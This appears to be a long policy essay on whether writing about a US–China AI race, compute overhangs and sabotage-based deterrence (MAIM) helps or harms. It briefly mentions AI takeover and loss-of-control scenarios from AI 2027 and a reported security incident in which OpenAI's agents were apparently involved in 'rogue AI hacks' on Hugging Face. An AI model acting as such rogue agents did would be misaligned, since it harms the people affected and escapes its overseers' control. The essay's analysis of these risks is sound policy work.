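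Aschenbrenner predicted that China would pursue AGI seriously once the technology's importance became obvious, and he advised Americans to plan on a "full-throated Chinese AGI effort". He did not claim that such an effort was already under way. This makes the essay hard to test, because evidence that China was doing little in 2024 doesn't refute a prediction about what it would do later.

Transformer calls Aschenbrenner's essay widely read. *Against racing to AGI* describes it as "reportedly" influential in American policy circles, and the evidence justifies that caution. Some readers did change their minds. One wrote in an online discussion that the essay had converted them to a national security approach, and that a rebuttal had then left them "a little chastened". This shows that the essay could persuade people, at least those who already follow AI closely, and that the effect can be reversed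 within weeks, but it is little evidence of how officials responded. Axios noted at the time that Aschenbrenner's view of AGI was a minority one in the industry and that he had a stake in the matter as an AI investor. His fund, which mainly invests in energy, chips and data centres, now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

### Did the essay help create the danger it described?

Critics soon charged that by presenting a national race as inevitable, the essay made one more likely. The charge draws on securitisation theory, a branch of international relations. A speaker securitises an issue by persuading an audience that it threatens the survival of something they value, so that they accept measures they would normally reject. Which measures they accept depends on what the speaker says is under threat. Rivals have a reason to restrain one another if superintelligence threatens humanity,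 but if it threatens the United States because China may get it first, the obvious response is to develop it faster.

Aschenbrenner's wording heavily emphasizes the nation. He mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of his seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one refers unambiguously to the danger AI poses to humanity.

The political scientist Nathan Sears supplied the historical part of the argument. He examined ten attempts to persuade the great powers that all of humanity was in danger from threats such as nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. Where governments came to see the issue mainly as a contest between nations, they usually failed to deal with the common danger. The response to the ozone hole was one of the more successful.

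This is a good reason to worry about the framing, but it doesn't show that essays produce it. Governments may describe a danger in national terms because they already distrust each other. If so, the distrust explains both the language and the failure. Word counts are similarly limited, since they measure what Aschenbrenner emphasized and not what his readers did about it.

The essay also had defenders among people who worry about AI safety. Some thought Aschenbrenner's confident tone was fair if his predictions were correct. Others thought a pause or an international project was unlikely, and that the national security establishment was the only part of the American government likely to act, particularly under a Republican president. Their defence depends on security officials taking up the safety problem along with the race, as Aschenbrenner was counting on them to do. The critics answered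 that a government which believes its survival depends on winning will find it very hard to slow down later, even with a comfortable lead.

### Could it wake China?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Aschenbrenner whether publishing his essay might alert China. Aschenbrenner admitted this was a difficult trade-off and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read it.

The number of readers may be a poor measure of the risk, because the essay could influence Beijing even if Xi Jinping never reads it. American officials could absorb its argument, begin to treat AI as primarily a military matter, and so give Beijing a reason to do the same. China has often taken up Western ideas. Communism came from Europe, and Western writers' alarm about population growth helped inspire the one-child policy.

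Genetic enhancement is a more recent comparison. Some of its Western supporters predicted that China would use it to breed cleverer children. When the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of babies, Western ethicists protested, and China sent him to prison for three years. Western governments had never treated the technology as a security question, and neither did China. On this argument, governments often do what seems normal for a government in their position, and they learn what is normal from other governments.

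The comparison makes the argument plausible but does little to prove it. Chinese officials could have had domestic reasons to punish He, and AI offers commercial and military benefits that gene-edited babies do not. But Aschenbrenner's timetable makes the concern more serious for him than for most authors. If superintelligence was only about three years away, a rival that failed to recognize the stakes for another year or two might never catch up, so alerting it risked a great deal.

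If the danger does come from an essay's effect on American policy, an author can't avoid it by keeping the essay away from Chinese readers. China would still see the resulting export controls, budgets and speeches.

### How the race story reached Washington

Much of the race story was in place years before Aschenbrenner wrote. According to a May 2026 account in Transformer, American fears of losing to China began in 2017, when China's State Council issued its "New Generation AI Development Plan" to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2021, a national commission led by former Google head Eric Schmidt called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

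The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on chip exports in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT and 20 months before "Situational Awareness". In the Cairo Review article *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the analyst Paul Triolo writes that a general concern about misuse of AI became a concern about China in 2021 and 2022, including the fear that China might reach AGI first.

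Earlier publications may well have contributed to that turn. Transformer says the controls were partly a response to the belief that the first country to build AGI would gain irreversible dominance, and it cites a WIRED report that traced the key work to a handful of officials. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. This link is probably the strongest evidence that ideas about decisive advantage reached policymakers, and those ideas seem to have spread more through careers and personal networks than through any single essay. But Matheny's former job doesn't show which arguments persuaded officials. Advanced chips also have ordinary military uses, so an administration could have wanted to deny them to China without any theory of superintelligence.

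Transformer's account has a point of view and does not independently confirm Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's work. Its author wrote the underlying research paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, a long-standing critic of the race story. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two of the institutions it names as influences on the administration.

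The case that Aschenbrenner influenced the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission currently rests on timing and resemblance. The commission recommended its "Manhattan Project-like program" five months after "Situational Awareness" appeared, and the two documents share an analogy and a goal. *Against racing to AGI* presents them side by side as statements of the same view. But the analogy was already familiar. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that he had been using the claim as a sales pitch. In May 2023 Samuel Hammond proposed a Manhattan Project for AI safety in *Politico*. The commission could therefore have picked up the phrase elsewhere, and showing that Aschenbrenner made the difference would require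 drafts, correspondence or testimony from commissioners.

Altman's failed pitch also shows that officials don't automatically believe alarming claims about China. He was speaking privately to people whose job was to know what China was doing, and at least one of them saw through it.

### The slogan and the theory

It is even less clear that the commission's recommendation changed policy. Two months after it appeared, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, found that it had not yet significantly influenced American military or industrial policy. The main aim in Washington was still to preserve a general technological advantage over China. Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, so they had no obvious reason to play down the recommendation's influence.

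Under President Trump, the language of an AI race became more forceful, while the theory that the winner would gain a decisive advantage lost support. The 2025 AI Action Plan begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Yet Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology instead of Chinese. That is a contest for market share, with no point at which the loser becomes helpless. It also explains why an administration that talked constantly about beating China could favor selling it chips. An official who expected the first AGI to settle the balance of power would have found those sales much harder to defend.

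So an essay can fail to spread its main claim and still lend authority to a slogan. Many people found the slogan useful. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, warned on a website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the government on the Action Plan, and used the threat from China to argue for building data centres faster and loosening copyright rules.

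*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the result as a "deregulation sacrifice", in which politicians give up domestic safeguards for the sake of the race. It cites a May 2025 Senate hearing at which Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, while Altman asked for regulation "that does not slow us down". A literature review, *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, found that critics of the cold war framing similarly complain that it exaggerates China's abilities and serves commercial interests.

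Companies facing regulation or seeking contracts would have talked about China anyway, which weakens the case against strategic writers. The case still has some force, because lobbyists need respectable arguments that senators can repeat, and a long essay by a former insider makes such arguments easier to find. Rendall and colleagues compare the AI industry to earlier groups that had privileged information and a private interest in exaggerating foreign threats. If the comparison is right, the most influential writing about the race may be writing that serves a company's interests, whether or not its author intended that.

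### Was China racing?

The Cambridge professor Ó hÉigeartaigh argued against the race story in a 2026 book chapter, "The Most Dangerous Fiction". He presented much of the evidence with the independent researcher Kristy Loke in The Wire China. They argued that most influential policy advisers in China did not expect current methods to lead to AGI soon, and that the leadership had not made AGI a national target. The government mainly wanted factories and services to adopt AI, so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of Manhattan Project-style investment, but they did find growing official attention to safety. Their examples included a 2024 proposal for an "AI security oversight system" and a government-supported association launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

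Later documents fit their account fairly well. Transformer reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The government had also made no concerted move to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a serious state project would need. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, far less than the $13 billion Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. Translation adds to the confusion, because the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests wide application more than a single breakthrough.

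Some evidence pointed the other way. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba had all said that they wanted to build AGI, and the Five-Year Plan that China released in March 2026 promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a trillion-yuan investment announcement by the Bank of China and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. The travel advice suggests that the government considers its AI experts strategically valuable, but it is still far from a crash programme. The same work quotes a passage that calls the story of a US–China race for dominance a fiction and places the real race to AGI among mostly American companies.

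If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's evidence is right, China was not already racing to superintelligence when American authors said it was. But the same evidence also makes it harder to argue that those authors have since started a race. "Situational Awareness" had been public for almost two years when Transformer reported that China showed little sign of racing. If the essay or the American policies that followed it had prompted China to race, some signs should have appeared by then, unless the programme was secret. Critics can consistently say that race writing is inaccurate and might become self-fulfilling, but they can't use this evidence to show that it already has.

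### What reached Chinese readers

The reception of *AI 2027* shows more directly how such writing spreads. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, and four co-authors published this detailed scenario in April 2025. In it, China recognizes the importance of AGI in mid-2026, concentrates its research in one company and steals an American model. The scenario has two endings. In one, the Americans race ahead and AI takes over the world. In the other, they slow down, bring their AI under control and strike a deal with a weaker Chinese system. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the scenario predicts a race without recommending one.

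Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave everyone "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Vance's answer is awkward for anyone who hoped the scenario would make a slowdown more attractive, since in its happier ending the United States slows down while China does not. But his answer doesn't show that the scenario caused his fear of China, which was common in Washington long before April 2025. A reader can finish a warning about racing with the same opinions as before and a more vivid picture of the rival. Nobody recorded Vance's views immediately before and after he read the scenario, so the interview shows that he read it but not whether it influenced him.

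The scenario met a quieter reception in China. A search of news sites, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, focused on 4 to 7 April 2025, found nine Chinese-language items about it. An article published within a day or so on two mainstream platforms, Sina Finance and *The Paper*, reproduced the timeline with everything about China removed. One uploader posted the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the scenario's authors, stopping before the discussion of a race with China. Four of the nine items left out the rivalry almost completely, although one of these kept a line about China awakening in mid-2026 and joked that it had already woken up. The other five mentioned the race, some only briefly. One blogger wrote about it at length but referred to China as "East Big".

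Most of the items attracted very little attention. One video had 105 views, another had 844, and a faithful summary presented as science fiction had 24. The exception was a discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, which had more than 155,000 views. Several people there thought the forecast was political and designed to influence American policy. Many objected that it cast China as the villain, and a few responded by calling for a tougher line against the United States or for taking Taiwan. These readers seem to have taken the scenario as evidence of American intentions and of how people close to OpenAI saw China.

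Nine items from the first few days can't establish what Chinese officials thought. Officials can read English, and the original website was accessible in China without special software. It is also unclear who removed the references to China. A cautious writer, an editor or a censor could have done it, either because the subject was too sensitive to print or because it wasn't worth the trouble. The search does make one version of the fear less likely, in which a striking American scenario quickly persuades the Chinese public that a race is under way. If the scenario reached Chinese policymakers, it probably did so through their own analysts, which a search of Bilibili would not have detected.

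The clearest testimony about harm concerns a government document, the White House's Action Plan. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the plan was released in the summer of 2025. A Chinese participant at one meeting said that its opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark by an unnamed person, which Sacks passed on to Transformer, but it is one of the few pieces of evidence about the last step that comes from China. The mechanism is plausible, since American race talk could weaken the people in China who argue for caution even if it doesn't persuade Chinese leaders to start a crash programme.

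The Chinese government still officially supported caution at the time. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report in The Wire China that Premier Li Qiang announced a Chinese plan for AI governance at the same conference, which called for global solidarity in keeping AI safe and controllable. The American government's plan came out at almost the same time, so the Chinese plan isn't evidence of how Beijing reacted to it.

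### From the entente to calls for a slowdown

By the autumn of 2026, some of the Americans who had spread the language of decisive advantage were asking for a slower pace, most prominently Dario Amodei of Anthropic. His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" proposed an "entente strategy", which he credited to an unpublished RAND draft. A group of democracies would expand their AI quickly while denying rivals the chips to keep up. Authoritarian countries could then either become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits or face a much stronger military alliance. A Chinese official could read this as a plan for regime change.

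In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown. Calling for one is compatible with wanting to stay ahead of China, and a lead would make it easier to slow down without falling behind, as Aschenbrenner had argued two years earlier.

The literature that spread the idea of a decisive advantage also spread the idea that a race could end in loss of control, which defenders of open strategic writing can cite as a benefit. By July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the American government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. That month, several members of the *AI 2027* team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rendall and colleagues list among proposals for international limits or a moratorium on superintelligence.

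The evidence for this benefit has the same weakness as the evidence for the harm, which is that it relies on the order of events. The calls for restraint came after the published warnings, but by then AI systems had also become far more capable, and some had caused security incidents, including one involving OpenAI's agents and the software company Hugging Face that investigators reported on in August 2026. Such an incident could have changed an executive's mind even if he had never read any writing on strategy. Crediting the warnings with the calls to slow down just because they came first would also mean blaming "Situational Awareness" for the commission's Manhattan Project.

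The calls for restraint had not ended talk of a race either. In September 2026, President Trump played down demands for a slowdown, and Rendall and colleagues quote his declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The American and Chinese governments had nevertheless stayed in contact. In May, Transformer relayed a report that they were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Bessent had recently written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

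## Who gains from published analysis of compute overhangs?

An analysis of compute overhangs estimates what existing chips could do. Regulators and treaty drafters need that estimate, but it may also help someone building AI. An essay claiming that China is racing, by contrast, can change policy without telling anyone how to build AI.

### How an overhang forms

A compute overhang forms when existing chips could support more capable AI than their owners can currently build with them. Companies and governments buy chips for many purposes, and most chips keep working for years, so the supply accumulates. Developers may not know an algorithm good enough to make full use of them, or a law or voluntary pause may rule out large training runs. If somebody finds the algorithm, or the pause ends, the same chips can suddenly do far more.

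Many of these chips are outside the leading laboratories. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the best-resourced developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves roughly sixfold a year. Suppose a laggard owns 10,000 chips and the leader owns 100,000. If the gain applies in full, after two years the laggard's chips can do the work of 6 × 6 × 10,000 = 360,000 chips running the old algorithms. The laggard can then train anything the leader could have trained two years earlier.

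The laggard still hasn't overtaken the leader, whose own chips are now worth 3.6 million old ones. To do so, it needs either the leader to stop or a more than tenfold improvement that the leader doesn't have. An overhang is therefore more useful to a state that wants a particular capability, such as help with cyberattacks, than to one that wants to be ahead.

The gain may not apply in full to a small stock of chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses estimates of how much the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improved on an older one. It made training 6 times as efficient at about 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at about 10^17. With those figures, a leader with 100 times the laggard's computing power would have an effective lead of about 470 times, even though both used the same design.

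Other estimates are more encouraging for laggards. A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests that the computing power needed to match an existing model may fall 60-fold annually, or 3,600-fold over two years. One critic objected that the estimate depends on models such as Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient algorithms by using many more chips, which makes such models unusually easy to match with less computing power. A government that planned around the wrong estimate could misjudge the computing power needed to catch up by a factor of 100.

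### What a laggard could do with the analysis

The simplest lesson for a country that is behind is that catching up takes less hardware than it assumed. CNAS, a Washington think tank, has published a projection that the cost of training a model of any given capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, through better algorithms and chips. A government that had dismissed a project as unaffordable could conclude that it only had to wait. But that would do little to reassure a government that expects the first country to build AGI to dominate the rest.

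A laggard might also decide to stockpile chips. Better algorithms make old chips more useful, but newer chips are usually better value, so stockpiling makes sense mainly for a buyer that expects to lose access to newer ones. A country facing export controls already has that reason to stockpile.

A laggard's clearest opportunity comes when the leader pauses. In the example, if the leader stops and algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, the laggard reaches the leader's level in about 15 months. This assumes that algorithms would improve as fast without the leader's researchers, which seems unlikely if they had been making many of the discoveries. Still, anyone who knows the rate of improvement can do this calculation, so an essay that includes it mostly draws attention to an option laggards could work out themselves.

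### The overhang argument against pausing

OpenAI used the idea of a compute overhang in 2023 to argue for building AGI early. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Sam Altman argued that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand and regulate AI. He added that many at the company thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang". If developers waited, chips would become more plentiful and powerful, so the first AGI could improve suddenly.

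The size of the jump depends on what the pause stops. Suppose a country bans large training runs for a year while its stock of chips doubles. If researchers still make algorithms six times as efficient, the first run after the ban can use 12 times the effective compute of the last run before it. If algorithm research stops too, the factor is 2. If chip purchases also stop, there is no jump. The argument therefore supports a broader pause at least as well as it supports no pause, and Altman himself wrote that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of training compute.

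A jump would also usually take AI only to about where it would have been without the pause. After a year-long pause, society would have to adapt to a year's progress at once, but it would have had an extra year to prepare. After a short pause, there would be little progress to adapt to at once. In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, it would rise by about 23 percent in six weeks.

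Some readers were suspicious of OpenAI's argument because it suited the company. In the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, one reader wondered whether Altman was rationalizing what he already wanted to do. The reader accepted that short timelines might help coordination, but thought that releasing ChatGPT had shortened them while making coordination harder. In the Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander compared OpenAI to a hypothetical ExxonMobil that promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

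Another reader pointed out that "overhang" has two meanings. Altman seems to have meant the hardware that would build up during a delay. But the term can also mean the room developers still have to use more chips. AGI built very soon would leave a lot of that room, so moving early makes this second kind of overhang larger. Analysts using different definitions could therefore give opposite advice even if they agreed on every number.

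Altman's later conduct is hard to reconcile with his argument. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* criticizes his plans for new chip factories, which would add to the hardware that a better algorithm could exploit. The writer thought the criticism had aged well after OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. A better algorithm would make even chips in constant use more powerful, which weakens the reply OpenAI could give, that its chips are not idle. At least in this case, the company that published the argument was one of the beneficiaries, because the argument favored building the products it wanted to sell.

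### Essays and demonstrations

A rival may learn more from a working system than from any essay. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern asks what the United States would do after reaching AGI a year or two before China. Other countries would then know that AGI was possible and increasingly understand how to build it, and they could borrow, steal or imitate the American version.

The argument began as Gwern's comment on the physicist Steve Hsu's impressions of China. Larks (2024) reproduced the comment in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. As Gwern understood Hsu, Chinese institutions avoided daring research but were very good at following up once they had a clear objective. They could let the Americans pay for the uncertain research and then produce the result more cheaply, as the carmaker BYD did after Tesla.

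Gwern had overstated Hsu's case. One commenter quoted Hsu's podcast, in which he described national plans to build data centres and make the necessary chips. Hsu then clarified that Chinese government and industry were coordinating to stay at the frontier of AI. A fast follower like this is already paying attention, so it would not need an essay or a demonstration to alert it, but it would still gain from seeing which approach worked.

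Even a demonstration can fail to persuade people with large budgets. In 2020 Andy Jones argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that developers could already build systems orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones. He expected OpenAI's GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook within months. Nine months later nobody had announced one, and Jones conceded that such people were much harder to convince than he had thought. The companies had both a working model and an essay explaining its significance, but they still took years to scale up that far.

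### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations each (Kaplan, 2026). These included some that had advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and he thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run.

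Completing 10^26 operations within a few months takes a modest amount of hardware for a state. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 30,000 of them would complete 10^26 operations in a little over three months.

But the final training run uses only part of the computing power a developer needs. Developers also use chips for experiments, for generating training data and for serving customers, and Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research. A rival with 30,000 chips could have enough for the final run but too few for the research that made it so efficient. It would have to copy that research, and Kaplan's number doesn't describe the methods.

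Anthropic is more careful about disclosing how it develops its models. When the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the removed information "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently considered the compute figure less dangerous to release than the evidence it had redacted a month earlier.

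Part of this news was already public. Willison (2025) had quoted a note in which Anthropic said that its Sonnet 3.7 model did not reach 10^26 operations and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. A rival that believed this prediction would have overestimated what most of the 2026 models required, so the new disclosure corrected an impression that Anthropic had helped to create.

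By 6:35 the next morning in Beijing, the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart (机器之心) had published a detailed account of the correction, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). It highlighted three unreleased models in Kaplan's charts. The best scored 186.3 on Anthropic's internal capability index, compared with 179.4 for its strongest public model. Rivals therefore also learned how far Anthropic's private work was ahead of its products.

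The compute figure is probably of limited use to OpenAI or Google, which train frontier models themselves. It matters more to a company or government that had given up on training frontier models for lack of chips. There is no evidence yet that any such company or government has changed its mind.

### Why Anthropic published it

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published the company's pretraining losses in November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further, so lower is better. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on loss and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

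Kaplan supported shared measures but thought a limit on loss alone would miss too much. 机器之心 reports that his charts show almost the same loss for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, though o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4o only 127. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. The overhang in these comparisons is in models rather than chips, because better reinforcement learning got much more out of similar pretraining.

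The compute figure had a more direct political use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 training operations to decide which models count as frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish argued that this threshold could miss highly capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) had already reported the gap in September. Anthropic had been recommending a lower threshold of 10^25 since June.

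McCandlish admitted that the disclosure would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, but he thought the issue was too important for secrecy. He also expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers. That makes his motives more credible, but the figures are also flattering because they suggest that Anthropic's researchers achieve more with less compute.

### What regulators and treaty designers learn

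A regulator who believed the earlier estimates would have assumed that a 10^26 threshold covered nearly every frontier model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using such thresholds only to identify models for closer examination, and updating them as the technology changed. Anthropic's figures show that such updates soon become necessary. Even the proposed tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of sixfold annual progress.

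The disclosure also raises problems for a treaty. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) considered what it meant for *AI 2040: Plan A*. That plan would make algorithmic advances public, assuming inspectors could monitor every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. If frontier training needs fewer chips, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than the plan assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

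Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models might not include the most dangerous ones. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 had taken 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods were about three times as efficient. On those numbers, reproducing it would still take about 10^26 operations. But Kaplan had just said that outsiders' estimates like this one were too high. A treaty designer would want the actual figure for the strongest models, and Anthropic did not give it.

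Limiting chips would not stop algorithmic innovation from reducing the number required. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the computing power used to develop 36 innovations in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically.

Another approach is to monitor how companies use all their chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide computing power between research and other work. In their example, slowing down means cutting the share for research on more capable AI from 66 to 20 percent. They concede that companies could evade the basic version, but think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside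 frontier labs*, Anthropic had already offered compute allocation as a public measure of progress. Such a rule could restrain a developer that never exceeds 10^26 operations in a single run, because the experiments behind an efficient run also use chips.

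## Does deterrence by sabotage require the options to be public?

An estimate of what old chips can do might help a rival build AI, and a study of sabotage might help a rival stop others from building it. Deterrence is an argument for publishing the study but not the estimate, because a threat can't deter a government that has never heard of it. But some methods of sabotage work only if the target doesn't know about them, so publishing those would weaken the threat.

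### The case for MAIM

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy", which introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. Schmidt formerly headed Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data.

The argument begins with a state close to building superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, including its rivals. The rivals are also in danger if it keeps control, because it might quickly develop weapons that overcome their nuclear deterrents, and they could not rely on a promise of peaceful use. They therefore have a reason to disable the project whichever outcome they expect. A state that understands this will expect to lose its project before finishing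 it, and so should hesitate to start.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, the route to dominance that most worries Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development entirely by themselves. Critics had pointed out that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of that size into an overwhelming one, and that humans would be especially likely to lose control during one.

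The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM relies on a threat to act before a dangerous project is complete, rather than to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the target needn't know who sabotaged it, since a government that expects its project to fail has a reason not to start.

"Superintelligence Strategy" arranges the options on an escalation ladder that runs from espionage and covert sabotage through overt cyberattacks to physical attacks and broader hostilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to explain this ladder to one another, connect sabotage to specific security interests, discuss which AI projects they would not tolerate, and eventually accept inspections. They also advise states to protect AI projects against terrorists more than against superpowers, because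 a rival might see heavy protection as a drastic escalation. They hope deterrence will hold for some years, until states can verify one another's restraint.

### Threats that stop working when revealed

In *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long study what they call clandestine capabilities, which, unlike a new tank, may stop working once the enemy learns about them. The title refers to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically answer an American attack by destroying all life on earth. The machine deters nobody because the Soviets have not yet announced it, though it would still have worked if they had. The United States faced a harder choice in the 1960s, when its forces learned to track Soviet missile submarines. Its leaders kept this secret in case the Soviets responded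 by making the submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually revealed the secret, the Soviets did make their submarines quieter, and the United States took years to recover part of the tracking ability it had lost.

Announcing a secret capability without proving it may achieve little, because the adversary can dismiss the announcement as a bluff. Proving it is more convincing but may show the adversary what to fix.

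Most earlier scholars concluded that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long argue that states have more reason to reveal them in a long peacetime competition, where impressing a rival may be worth some loss of effectiveness in a war. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it, and if they doubt the adversary could counter it.

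Their Cold War examples include one capability that the United States revealed and one that it allegedly concealed. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications, which showed that Moscow's account was a lie. The capability wasn't unique, and Moscow would have found it expensive to change its procedures. By contrast, the United States allegedly concealed CANOPY WING, an electronic warfare programme against Soviet command systems, because the Soviets could fairly easily have fixed the weaknesses it exploited.

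Covert sabotage of an AI project is probably like CANOPY WING, since a developer that learned how it worked could repair the weakness. Conventional military force is more like the tank, because everyone knows the great powers have it and it still works. A government can therefore openly threaten the violent options at the top of the escalation ladder, but it can't demonstrate the milder ones without risking their effectiveness. If so, public deterrence will tend to depend on the actions most likely to start a war.

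A government can sometimes avoid this trade-off by revealing what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding the Soviets misleading technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. The deception may have contributed, but the Soviets might have failed without it.

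In *Article Review 145*, a review of the article, Naval War College professor Holmes (2020) recommends the same approach for weapons in general. He suggests revealing a capability, meaning the ability to do something, while concealing technical data about the equipment that provides it. He also cites Henry Kissinger's formula, in which deterrence is the product of capability, will, and the opponent's belief in both. If belief is zero, deterrence is zero, however good the weapon. Soviet warships benefited from such belief because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, which made them look more powerful than better American ships that stored missiles inside the hull.

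### The reasoning, the categories and the methods

Writing about sabotage can explain why states would attempt it, what broad kinds of action they might take, or exactly how they could do it. Deterrence depends on the rival knowing why it might be attacked, and a government that sees its AI project as ordinary scientific progress may not realize that another government sees the project as a threat to its own survival. Explaining this is an idea hazard because it gives a motive for sabotage to readers who had never considered it. The explanation can also become a self-fulfilling forecast if governments prepare to attack because they expect to be attacked.

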